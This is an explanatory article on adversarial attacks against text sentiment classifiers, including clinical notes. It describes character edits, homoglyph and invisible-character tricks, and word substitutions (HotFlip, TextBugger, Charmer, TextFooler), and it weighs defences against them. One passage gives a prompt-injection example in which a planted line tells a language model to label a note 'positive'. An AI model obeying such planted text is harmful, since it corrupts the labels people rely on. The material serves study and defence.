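# Adversarial Examples in Text Classification: How Small Edits Change Sentiment Predictions in Clinical and Other Documents

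## Sentiment classifiers and the definition of an adversarial example

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts texts by the attitude they express, usually into "positive" and "negative". Firms use such programs on product reviews, and medical researchers have tried them on nursing notes, discharge summaries and patients' comments. An adversarial example is a text edited so that the classifier's output changes but the correct label, as a human would give it, does not. The edit can be as small as one mistyped letter or one swapped word. Researchers also call the edit a perturbation. An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples against a given classifier.

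A classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary text and still fail when a few words are changed. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy on test reviews from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing, on average, about one word in twenty.

### From text to label

A classifier computes with numbers, so it first has to convert text into them. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's integer in a fixed vocabulary. Each integer corresponds to an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. The model combines the embeddings into a score for each class, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

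In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built a film-review classifier with a vocabulary of 10,000 frequent words and one entry for all other words. Each word had an embedding of 128 numbers. A recurrent network processed the embeddings in order, updating a running state at each word. The program then averaged these states over the review and converted the average into two probabilities.

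Many later experiments instead use BERT, a pretrained model from 2018. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to predict hidden tokens from the words around them (Tiwari and Zhang, 2024, *Implications of Minimum Description Length for Adversarial Attack in Natural Language Processing*). A developer then trains it further on labelled examples of one task to produce a fine-tuned classifier. BERT still starts by looking up tokens in a fixed table, but its layers then adjust each word's vector to its neighbours, so "comfortable" has different vectors in "comfortable at rest" and "comfortable with the plan".

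### What counts as sentiment

Researchers can use the star ratings on review sites as sentiment labels instead of labeling the reviews themselves. In the Yelp data that Jin and colleagues used, a review with one or two stars counts as negative and a review with four or five stars as positive. Because the person who wrote the review also chose the rating, there is little doubt about the correct label.

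A nurse's note has no star rating and may contain no opinion. Morsy, Peters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* that polarity in clinical notes often reflects the patient's condition or prognosis, whereas in a review it expresses a preference. The kind of document also matters. According to *Distinguishing Clinical Sentiment* (2019), a paper on psychiatric records, Denecke and Deng (2015) compared word use and sentiment in nurse letters, discharge summaries and radiology reports with those in medical blogs and drug reviews. A drug review is similar to a product review because a patient is judging a treatment, while a radiologist who writes "severe" is grading a finding.

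*Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* (Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues, 2018) defines sentiment as the nurse's impressions and attitudes. The study had no labelled nursing notes to train a classifier on, so it used TextBlob, a general-purpose tool with a list of scored adjectives and adverbs. TextBlob averages the scores it finds in a text, after reversing the sign for negation and scaling for intensifying words, and returns a number from -1 to 1. One sample note, about a worried patient whose systolic blood pressure ran from the 70s to the 90s, scored +0.73 entirely because of the word "pleasant". Another, about a 25-year-old man with seven gunshot wounds, scored +0.1 because the list gives "old" a slightly positive value.

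Across 27,477 intensive care patients, these crude scores were still somewhat related to survival. Adding them to a severity-of-illness model raised its AUROC from 0.8092 to 0.8189. (AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived.) Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, consider a gain of that size too small to justify a bedside tool. A correlation with mortality is also weak evidence that the scores measure a nurse's attitude, and the gunshot note gives reason to doubt that they do.

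Martin-Loeches and Cai report that tools built for clinical language reached rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.84 with clinicians' labels, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for general-purpose classifiers. But clinicians' labels are themselves unreliable. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked five clinicians to label 300 intensive care notes by whether the writer believed the patient was improving, deteriorating or doing neither, with a fourth option for notes that gave no sign of the writer's opinion. Their agreement had a Fleiss kappa of 0.19, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five gave the same label to only 32 notes.

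The correct sentiment label depends partly on whose view it should capture. In *The Point of View of a Sentiment* (2024), ten physicians and ten people without medical training labelled the same 39 sentences from psychiatric notes. The physicians had to imagine having written the sentence and give their attitude towards the patient. The others had to imagine being the patient and say how the description made them feel. Because these are different tasks, a classifier trained on one group's labels would not necessarily match the other's.

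A narrower question can increase agreement. Morsy and colleagues had one clinical expert and one nonclinical annotator label 165 notes from the patient's perspective. When the two took the medical facts into account, they agreed on 87% of the notes (a Cohen kappa of 0.76). Only 7 of those notes were labelled positive, so we can conclude little from this result about how well people recognise good news in a chart.

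### The formal definition

Let F be the classifier, X the original text and X' the edited one. Jin and colleagues count X' as a valid adversarial example when

F(X') ≠ F(X) and Sim(X', X) ≥ ε.

Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1, and ε is a threshold the experimenter sets in advance. Without the similarity condition, the definition would be trivial, because anyone could change the output by replacing a positive review with a negative one, and the new output would be correct.

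The formula leaves out the correct label, Y(X), which is the label a competent human would give to X. An adversarial example in the full sense also needs Y(X') = Y(X), and the classifier should have been right at the start, so that F(X) = Y(X). Otherwise an edit that moved the classifier from a wrong answer to a right one would count as a successful attack. Alongside their formula, Jin and colleagues state that people should still assign the edited text to the same class and judge its meaning to be the same, and that it should read naturally.

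Only a person can supply Y(X'). The attack's search tries hundreds of candidate texts, too many to ask a person about each one, so it relies on Sim instead. Jin and colleagues compute Sim by converting both texts into vectors with a sentence encoder, a model that maps a whole sentence to one vector, and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They call this score "an approximation of semantic similarity".

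Such an approximation can miss a change in meaning. Suppose a note reads "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" and Sim is the share of words that stay the same. Replacing "comfortable" with "settled" gives 3/4, and so does replacing "mild" with "severe", even though the second edit changes the note's description of the patient. A sentence encoder is far better than counting words, but it still has this weakness, because "mild" and "severe" appear in the same kinds of sentence and models that learn from usage tend to give such words similar vectors. Sim can also fall below ε for a faithful paraphrase that shares few words with the original. Tests with human readers are needed to measure how often attacks preserve meaning.

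The condition Y(X') = Y(X) assumes that Y(X) exists, which is a problem for clinical notes more often than for film reviews. At least one clinician dissented on 268 of the 300 notes that Nagoor and colleagues collected. If competent readers disagree about the original note, a prediction that flips after a synonym swap may not be an error. Experiments on clinical sentiment therefore need notes with agreed labels, which are scarce.

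### A worked example with a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. Suppose that one has learned these weights from past notes:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| pleasant | +1.2 |
| comfortable | +0.9 |
| mild | +0.1 |
| settled | +0.1 |
| pain | -1.6 |

For the note "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain", the score is s = 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 - 1.6 = +0.6. The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(-s)) converts this score to a probability of 0.65 for "positive". The classifier labels a note "positive" when p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when s is above zero.

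Now suppose someone replaces "comfortable" with "settled" in the note. The score becomes 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 - 1.6 = -0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and the label changes to "negative". On many wards the two words would mean much the same. The classifier weights them differently only because of its training texts, where "comfortable" perhaps appeared mostly in positive notes and "settled" in notes of every kind.

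The swap works because it lowers the score by 0.8, and the original score was only 0.6 above the boundary. In general, replacing one word flips a positive label when the old word's weight minus the new word's weight exceeds the original score s. If the note had scored +2.0, this swap alone would have left it positive, and an attacker would have had to change more words.

Even this example depends on a judgement about meaning. Martin-Loeches and Cai warn that "patient comfortable" may be a statement about end-of-life care. In such a note, changing "comfortable" to "settled" could remove information a clinician needs, and the original label of "positive" may have been wrong.

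Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the example is close to the real mechanism in neural networks, even though these are not linear classifiers. They trace the weakness mainly to the networks' linear nature, whereas earlier explanations had focused on nonlinearity and overfitting. Some deployed methods are barely more complicated than the example. The TextBlob score in the nursing study is an average of word scores with a few adjustments, and without the word "pleasant" the low-blood-pressure note would have had no scored words.

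### What the attacker can see, and how researchers count success

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's gradients, which measure how much a small change to each number in each embedding would change the output. In the linear example, this amounts to reading the table of weights.

An attacker with black-box access sees only the output scores, but a few queries (submissions of candidate texts) are enough to find the words worth replacing. Deleting "comfortable" from the note lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.43, while deleting "mild" lowers it only to 0.62.

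With hard-label access, the attacker gets only the final label. Deleting either "comfortable" or "pleasant" from the note changes the label from "positive" to "negative", so the attacker cannot tell which word has the larger weight. Jin and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who receives confidence scores, while Papernot and colleagues use it for one who receives labels.

Clean accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier gets right before the attack, and after-attack accuracy is the share it gets right once the attack has edited them. The edited-word rate is the percentage of a text's words that the attack changed. Jin and colleagues reported these measures, along with the average number of queries, for black-box attacks on fine-tuned BERT classifiers, using 1,000 test texts from each dataset:

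| | MR (film reviews, one sentence) | IMDB (film reviews, full length) | Yelp (business reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 20 | 215 | 152 |
| Clean accuracy | 86.0% | 90.9% | 97.0% |
| After-attack accuracy | 11.5% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Edited-word rate | 16.7% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| Average queries per text | 166 | 1,134 | 827 |

Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. It depends on which texts are counted as attacked. On the IMDB reviews, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy by 77.3 percentage points, which is a success rate of 77% if all the reviews are counted and 85% if the count includes only those BERT had classified correctly, the only ones left to attack. Both methods are defensible, so comparing success rates between two papers means little without checking which denominator each used.

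The edited-word rate can also mislead because it doesn't account for which words changed. Changing three words in a twenty-word sentence gives a rate of 15%, but a reader may find all three changes acceptable. In a clinical note of more than 100 words, deleting a single "no" can reverse a finding with a rate below 1%.

### From images to text

Attacks on text classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". By 2004, researchers had noted that spammers could get past linear email filters by padding their messages with harmless words. The current line of research, however, started with images, and *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term in that setting.

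They treated an image as a list x of pixel values between 0 and 1 and looked for the smallest change r, measured by its length ‖r‖₂, such that the classifier assigned x + r to a chosen wrong class and every pixel stayed within range. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it. For the image classifier AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. A classifier still labeled about half of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but changes less than a tenth as large, aimed at a specific model, reduced its accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the altered images.

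For images, the condition that the true label stays the same is easy to meet because, as Szegedy and colleagues observed, imperceptible changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. Such changes can still matter to a linear score because their effects add up over many pixels. If an image has 784 pixels with weights averaging 0.05 in size, an imperceptible shift of 0.02 per pixel in the harmful direction moves the score by about 0.78, nearly as much as the swap of "comfortable" for "settled".

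Text cannot be changed in such small steps. The smallest edit to a sentence changes one character, and the reader can see it. Tiwari and Zhang sort attacks by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks insert, delete or swap letters, word-level attacks replace whole words, and sentence-level attacks alter groups of words. None of these changes can be made arbitrarily small, so researchers on text have had to replace "too small to see" with "does not alter the meaning", which is much harder to check.

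Papernot and colleagues had this problem when they applied the method to their film-review classifier. Gradients gave the direction in which to push each embedding, but almost every point in that direction corresponds to no word. They therefore picked a word in the review, replaced it with the vocabulary word whose embedding lay most nearly in the desired direction, and repeated this until the label flipped. By changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words, they made the classifier mislabel every one of 2,000 reviews.

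The reviews used for that result came from the network's own training data, and its clean accuracy on unseen reviews was only 78%. The search also had no constraint to preserve meaning or grammar. In one published example, "Excellent" replaced "I" to give "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". A human would probably still call it negative, so the label condition holds, but the sentence is plainly abnormal. Papernot and colleagues left the grammar to future work.

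### Neighbouring attacks

Two other kinds of attack can make a classifier give a wrong label, and they require different defences. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists them separately from the edits described here, which it calls evasion.

Poisoning happens before or during training. An attacker who slips mislabelled notes into the training data might cause the linear classifier to learn a weight of -0.9 for "comfortable", which would make it misclassify ordinary notes. Evasion does not change the weights. Papernot and colleagues stress that their attack works on a model already in use and needs no access to the training process or its data.

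Prompt injection concerns generative models, which take their instructions as text. If a hospital uses a large language model to label notes, someone could add a line to a note instructing the model to answer "positive" whatever the rest contains. A human reader would see that this command didn't belong there. Swapping "comfortable" for "settled" gives the model no command, and a clinician could read the edited note without noticing anything odd.

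## How character edits change the input a classifier reads

A misspelling can remove a word from a classifier's input even when a person barely notices it. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review that praises a "relentless and beautiful" work. Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" changed the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. A reader would still recognize the word, but the swap changes the tokens the model receives. How they change depends on how the model divides text.

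### One misspelled word in three kinds of model

A word-vocabulary model gives every word outside its vocabulary the same "unknown" embedding, including misspellings such as "beuatiful". *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is easy to cause. There are about 8 billion seven-letter strings, and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, so almost any typo falls outside it.

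If the linear classifier from the previous section gives "unknown" a weight of 0, misspelling "comfortable" as "comfrotable" in the note "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" has the same effect as deleting the word. The score falls from +0.6 to -0.3 and the label changes to "negative". In practice, "unknown" may not be neutral. In a collection of emails from the company Enron, Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words were in spam, which made it easier to push a legitimate email into the spam class than the reverse.

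A subword model such as BERT has no need to give up on an unfamiliar word, because it can build the word from pieces. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the remainder. Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary contains "beautiful", the pieces "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", and all single letters. (BERT's real vocabulary has about 30,000 entries and may split the word differently.)

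| Text | Word-vocabulary model | Subword model | Character model |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | beautiful | beautiful | b, e, a, u, t, i, f, u, l |
| beuatiful (swap) | unknown | be, ua, ti, ful | b, e, u, a, t, i, f, u, l |
| beutiful (deletion) | unknown | be, u, ti, ful | b, e, u, t, i, f, u, l |

The model learned the embeddings of these pieces from other words, so the four pieces together may not resemble "beautiful". BERT's later layers may still recover the word from its context. Many typos don't change the prediction, so an attacker searches for typos that do.

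A character model computes a word's vector directly from its letters, and a single edit can change that vector a lot, even when the spelling is almost the same. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018) give examples in *HotFlip* from a character-level classifier of news articles. When they changed "local" to "loral", the word with the nearest vector was "moral", and when they changed "talk" to "taln", it was "tall". The original word was not among the five nearest in either case. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is.

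### Which edits a reader can see

| Edit | Result | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | beautixful | A typo |
| Delete a letter | beutiful | A typo, easy to miss |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | beuatiful | A typo, easy to miss |
| Substitute a neighbouring key | beautigul | A typo |
| Insert a space | beau tiful | A gap in the word |
| Substitute a look-alike from the keyboard | beautifu1 | Very little in many fonts |
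| Substitute a look-alike from another alphabet | "beautiful" with a Cyrillic "a" | Usually nothing |
| Insert an invisible character | "beautiful" with a zero-width space inside | Nothing |
| Reverse the letters and add a direction control | "beautiful", stored as "lufituaeb" | Nothing |

Readers miss many of the visible edits too. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, had 297 online workers label original and edited texts and mark anything that looked suspicious. The workers found 30.1% of the edits, compared with 38.0% of the errors already in the texts. They noticed inserted spaces most easily, and often noticed a zero in place of an "o" but seldom a 1 in place of an "l". They gave the expected label to 94.9% of the edited texts and 95.5% of the originals.

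The edits in the last three rows of the table exploit Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same but have different numbers, so software treats them as different characters. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) notes that the resemblance between homoglyphs (look-alike characters) depends on the font. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 characters that could disrupt a text classifier without appearing on the screen. The reversal trick uses a Unicode control character that makes text run from right to left. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of language models that process source code, explains that the attacker stores the string backwards and the display reverses it again.

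Boucher and colleagues brought these edits together as an attack on language-processing systems. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of automatic fact-checking, reuses and describes their method. Because the inserted characters are missing from the model's vocabulary, the tokenizer outputs "unknown" or the wrong pieces. The attacker needs only black-box access to run an evolutionary search, which tries different combinations of edits, up to a fixed number, and keeps those that most reduce the correct label's score. In the fact-checking tests, the attack often changed the words that mattered most to a claim, such as names and main verbs.

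Criminals were using invisible characters before this research. According to *Fall of Giants*, the security team Avanan discovered in 2018 that phishing emails were getting past Microsoft's filters by including zero-width characters in the middle of malicious links.

### Choosing where to edit

Random typos reduce accuracy only slightly. When Gao and colleagues misspelled randomly chosen words in Yelp reviews, up to 30 per review, a word-level classifier's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 95.4%. To lower it much further, an attacker has to find the words the prediction depends on.

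HotFlip, the white-box attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, finds them with gradients. It represents each character as a list with one slot for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot of the character that is present and 0 in the others. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label y. Changing the j-th character of the i-th word from a to b moves the 1 from slot a to slot b. The first-order estimate of the change in loss is

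ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_ij^(b) - ∂J/∂x_ij^(a).

The attacker estimates how much a letter swap would raise the loss by taking the slope of the loss with respect to the candidate letter's slot and subtracting the slope for the present letter's slot. If the slope is -0.2 for the present letter and +0.9 for the candidate, the estimated increase is 0.9 - (-0.2) = 1.1. The attacker computes this difference for every position and every candidate letter, then makes the change with the largest value. The attacker gets all the slopes from one forward and one backward run of the model. Without gradients, testing every single-letter change to a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs.

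HotFlip treats an insertion as a change to one letter followed by more changes as the later letters move right, and a deletion as a similar series of changes as they move left. To choose several edits, it uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the best sets of edits at each step and recomputes the gradients after every edit. The gradient-based estimate of an edit's effect is accurate only for very small changes, and replacing a whole letter is a larger change, so the edit with the highest estimate may not be the most damaging one.

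The beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of articles for the news classifier when it could change up to 10% of the characters, even when success required the model to be 90% confident in a wrong topic. In one article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

An attacker without gradients can rank the words by querying the classifier. DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, replaces each word in turn with "unknown" and records the change in the output score F:

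R(x_i) = F(x_1, ..., x_i, ..., x_n) - F(x_1, ..., unknown, ..., x_n).

This takes about one query per word. The attack then misspells the highest-scoring words until it reaches its limit. Gao and colleagues also tried scores designed for recurrent networks. To score "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", one compares the output for "favorite restaurant" with the output for "restaurant". Another compares the output for "This is definitely my favorite" with the output for "This is definitely my".

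With a limit of 30 edits per review, edits chosen using the best of these scores reduced the word-level model's accuracy from 95.5% to 36.2% on Amazon reviews and from 95.9% to 34.5% on Yelp reviews. A character-level model's accuracy fell from about 95% to 46.4% on Amazon and 42.8% on Yelp. These are large changes to the text, though, since the Amazon reviews averaged 83 words and 30 misspelled words would be more than a third of an average review.

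DeepWordBug chooses the letters to change at random, which hardly matters against a word-vocabulary model because every misspelling becomes the same "unknown" token. TextBugger, the attack of Li and colleagues, instead selects edits by their effect on the classifier. In its black-box form, it first ranks the sentences by how strongly the classifier assigns each one, on its own, to the original class, then ranks the words in each sentence by the effect of deleting them. For each word, it tries inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or neighbouring-key letter, and substituting a word of similar meaning. It keeps whichever edit lowers the classifier's confidence most. The attack stops if the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.8 or below.

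In 2018 Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten sentiment services and models, using full-length film reviews. Success rates ranged from 65.7% to 100%. The attack always succeeded against Amazon's service, changing only 1.2% of the words, and succeeded 70.1% of the time against Google's. Li and colleagues reported the results to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem, so the figures describe the services as they were when tested.

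*ReinforceBug* (2021) tested TextBugger on other texts, including tweets and emails, and found that it changed more than 59% of the words on average. The paper therefore calls the attack's success rate an overestimate. The 1.2% figure doesn't generalise, though the different texts and target models may explain part of the gap.

Attackers who can't query the target can edit texts to fool a model of their own and hope that the same texts fool the target. Gao and colleagues found that texts edited to fool one recurrent network lowered the accuracy of similar networks from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The networks all converted misspellings to "unknown", which probably made transfer easier. Li and colleagues had less success with dissimilar systems. Film reviews edited to fool one of their offline models fooled the online services only 14.5% to 39.5% of the time.

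### What one or two letters can do

Pruthi and colleagues measured how small edits affect sentiment classifiers. They used single-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and allowed four kinds of edit: swapping two letters, deleting a letter, inserting a letter, or replacing one with a letter from a neighbouring key. People can usually read a word whose inner letters are jumbled, so they left the first and last letters of each word unchanged. They also didn't edit function words or words shorter than four letters.

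For one-letter attacks, the researchers tried every permitted edit until the label flipped. For two-letter attacks, they kept the edit that had lowered the model's confidence most, then tried every edit to the remaining words. This shortcut can miss a pair of edits that would flip the label, so the two-letter figures may understate how vulnerable the model is.

| What the model takes as input | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
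|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. The result is surprising because subword and character models can still use the undamaged part of a misspelled word, whereas a word-vocabulary model loses the whole word. Pruthi and colleagues explain it by the number of options open to the attacker. There are about 200 ways to insert a letter inside "beautiful", and nearly all of them have the same effect on a word-vocabulary model, but each gives the other models a different input, so the attacker can choose the most damaging one. The differences between edit types fit this explanation: "beautiful" allows only six swaps of adjacent inner letters, and one swap per review lowered BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, while one insertion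 lowered it to 46.2%.

BERT differs from the other three models in many ways besides its tokens, so the last row alone can't show that subwords are the cause. Comparing the word and character models is fairer, since both used the same kind of recurrent network. After one edit, the word model kept about three-quarters of its accuracy, while the character model kept less than half.

In a small check of meaning, 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews still had their original sentiment.

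### Correcting the spelling first

One defence is to run a spelling checker before the classifier. Li and colleagues passed their edited film reviews through Microsoft's checker, and the attack's success rate against Amazon's service fell from 100% to 20.8%. Gao and colleagues reduced a news classifier's accuracy to 12.28% with one-letter insertions, and an autocorrector restored it to 82.07%. When they deleted two letters from each chosen word instead, the autocorrector restored accuracy only to 33.67%. Both teams prepared their edits against a classifier without a checker. An attacker who knows about the checker can search for edits that survive it.

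Pruthi and colleagues made the test of their defence harder by attacking the corrector and the classifier together. Their corrector is a word-recognition model that describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping inner letters doesn't change this description, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same one. A recurrent network processes the descriptions in both directions along the sentence and predicts the intended words from their spelling and context. It was trained on film reviews with artificial typos.

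The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for any other word. Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling unknown words: keeping the word as typed, using a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and substituting the neutral word "a". With BERT as the classifier, accuracy after one edit was 68.0%, 73.0% and 75.0% respectively, compared with 45.8% without the defence. Substituting "a" still gave 68.0% after two edits, but it lowered accuracy on unedited text from 90.3% to 88.3%.

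The version with the second recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that substituted the neutral word "a", but it protected the classifier less. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, their term for the share of all edited versions of a sentence that still reach the classifier as distinct inputs. Sensitivity was 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. A corrector that makes more mistakes can protect the classifier better if its mistakes are always the same, because the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to choose from.

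Replacing rare words with "a" also loses information. In a paraphrase-detection test, it reduced accuracy on unedited text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser altered correctly spelled names. A recogniser with a general vocabulary might do the same to drug names in a discharge summary. Some correction would still be useful there, because of genuine typos.

The greater weakness of this defence is that its test restricted what attackers could do. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists five restrictions. Attackers could not change a word's first letter, change its last letter, edit words of fewer than four letters, edit the same word twice, or use any characters except lowercase English letters. The paper's own attack, Charmer, has none of these restrictions. It tries a space at every position in the text, selects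 the 20 positions where the space does the most damage, tries every available character at those positions, and keeps the best result. It repeats this process up to ten times.

On single-sentence film reviews, Charmer succeeded against BERT every time, with an average of 1.47 character edits. When the word recogniser was added and all five restrictions applied, it succeeded 70.34% of the time. With the recogniser but without the restrictions, it succeeded every time and needed an average of only 1.28 edits, fewer than against the undefended model. The recogniser depends on a word's first and last letters, so an attacker who can change those letters, or split a word with a space, can make it output the wrong word.

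Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested a defence that gives similarly spelled words a shared code. The attack's success rate against it was 0.96% under the restrictions, but rose to 98.09% when they lifted only the rule about lowercase English letters.

The restrictions on character edits were meant to keep each word legible. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a sentence can keep its sentiment even if one word becomes unreadable, which is reasonable for film reviews. Short words matter more in clinical notes. An attack allowed to edit them can turn "not" into "now" by changing one letter, which may change the correct label.

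Large language models had the same weakness, at least in that generation. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues prompted Llama 2-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, to classify the same kind of review, a faster version of Charmer succeeded 95.47% of the time with an average of 2.55 edits.

### Removing look-alike and invisible characters

Invisible characters are easier to deal with than typos because a program can delete them before tokenization, and some tokenizers do. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters meant to share a shape and another of characters that people commonly confuse, and a program can use these lists to convert each look-alike to a standard letter. *Tuning for TraceTarnish* (2025) describes an attack that uses such characters to disguise who wrote a text, and says the attack exploits engineers' reluctance to clean user input properly.

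*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular newer language models often recognise a look-alike as the original character. The study asked the models about each candidate and kept those they failed to identify, including a version of the digit 7 that people could read easily but Google's Gemini did not recognise. The aim was to make exam questions harder for the models to answer, so the result doesn't show how often a look-alike would flip a sentiment label.

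Cleaning has to preserve legitimate symbols, which takes some care in medical text. A filter that deleted every character outside the English keyboard would stop these attacks, but it would also turn a dose of "5 µg" into "5 g".

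## How word-substitution attacks find their replacements

A spelling corrector cannot undo an attack that replaces whole words, because the edited text contains no misspellings. But suitable replacements are harder to find than typos, which only have to leave the word recognisable. A replacement has to mean roughly the same as the original, fit the grammar of the sentence and still change the classifier's output. Every word-substitution attack therefore needs a source of candidate words and a way to choose among them.

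### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues named their black-box attack TextFooler. It starts by finding the words that matter most to the prediction. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label Y for the text X, and let X\w be the text without the word w. If deleting w leaves the label unchanged, the importance of w is the probability lost:

I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X\w).

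If the deletion changes the label to another class Z, the attack adds the probability that Z gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) - F_Y(X\w)] + [F_Z(X\w) - F_Z(X)].

With only two classes the brackets are equal, so a word whose deletion flips the label counts double. For the note "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" and the linear classifier used earlier, the ranking looks like this:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Label | Importance |
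|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.646 | positive | |
| pleasant | 0.354 | negative | 0.58 |
| comfortable | 0.426 | negative | 0.44 |
| mild | 0.622 | positive | 0.02 |
| pain | 0.900 | positive | -0.25 |

Next, the attack drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") from the ranking, because replacing them would usually break the grammar. The lists that Jin and colleagues used also include "none", so the attack leaves at least some negations in place.

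TextFooler then takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each one:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word's embedding. The embeddings come from Mrkšić and colleagues (2016), who adjusted ordinary word vectors to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart.
2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, so only an adjective can replace an adjective.
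3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those whose sentence-encoder similarity does not exceed the threshold ε.
4. It looks at the classifier's output for the surviving versions. If any of them changes the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and moves on to the next word.

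Suppose "pleasant" has two surviving candidates, "nice" with a weight of +1.0 and "agreeable" with a weight of +0.8. Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "agreeable", which lowers the score more, from +0.6 to +0.2. It then replaces "comfortable" with "settled", which lowers the score to -0.6 and changes the label. The result, "agreeable, settled, mild pain", has two edits, although replacing "comfortable" alone would have been enough. The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never checks whether an earlier edit is still necessary.

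In one published example, a recurrent network gave a negative label to a review that called a film's characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". The label became positive when TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

In the paper's description, the similarity filter compares each candidate text with the original, but in its pseudocode, the filter compares each candidate with the text as edited so far. If the filter follows the pseudocode, a series of small changes could each pass and together move the text far from the original.

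### How much each step contributes

Besides BERT, Jin and colleagues attacked a recurrent network and a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after the attack, with the share of words edited in brackets.

| | MR (film reviews, one sentence) | IMDB (film reviews, full length) | Yelp (business reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
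| Convolutional network | 78.0% to 2.8% (14.3%) | 89.2% to 0.0% (3.5%) | 93.8% to 1.1% (8.3%) |
| Recurrent network | 80.7% to 3.1% (14.9%) | 89.8% to 0.3% (5.1%) | 96.0% to 2.1% (10.6%) |
| BERT | 86.0% to 11.5% (16.7%) | 90.9% to 13.6% (6.1%) | 97.0% to 6.6% (13.9%) |

BERT was the most robust model, but not by much. Attacking it also took about twice as many queries per IMDB review as attacking the convolutional network. Even a small percentage of edited words can be many words. On Yelp, 13.9% of an average review is about 21 words, and each replacement could alter the meaning.

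To test the importance ranking, Jin and colleagues edited the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with the ranking, so most of the attack's effect comes from the choice of which words to edit.

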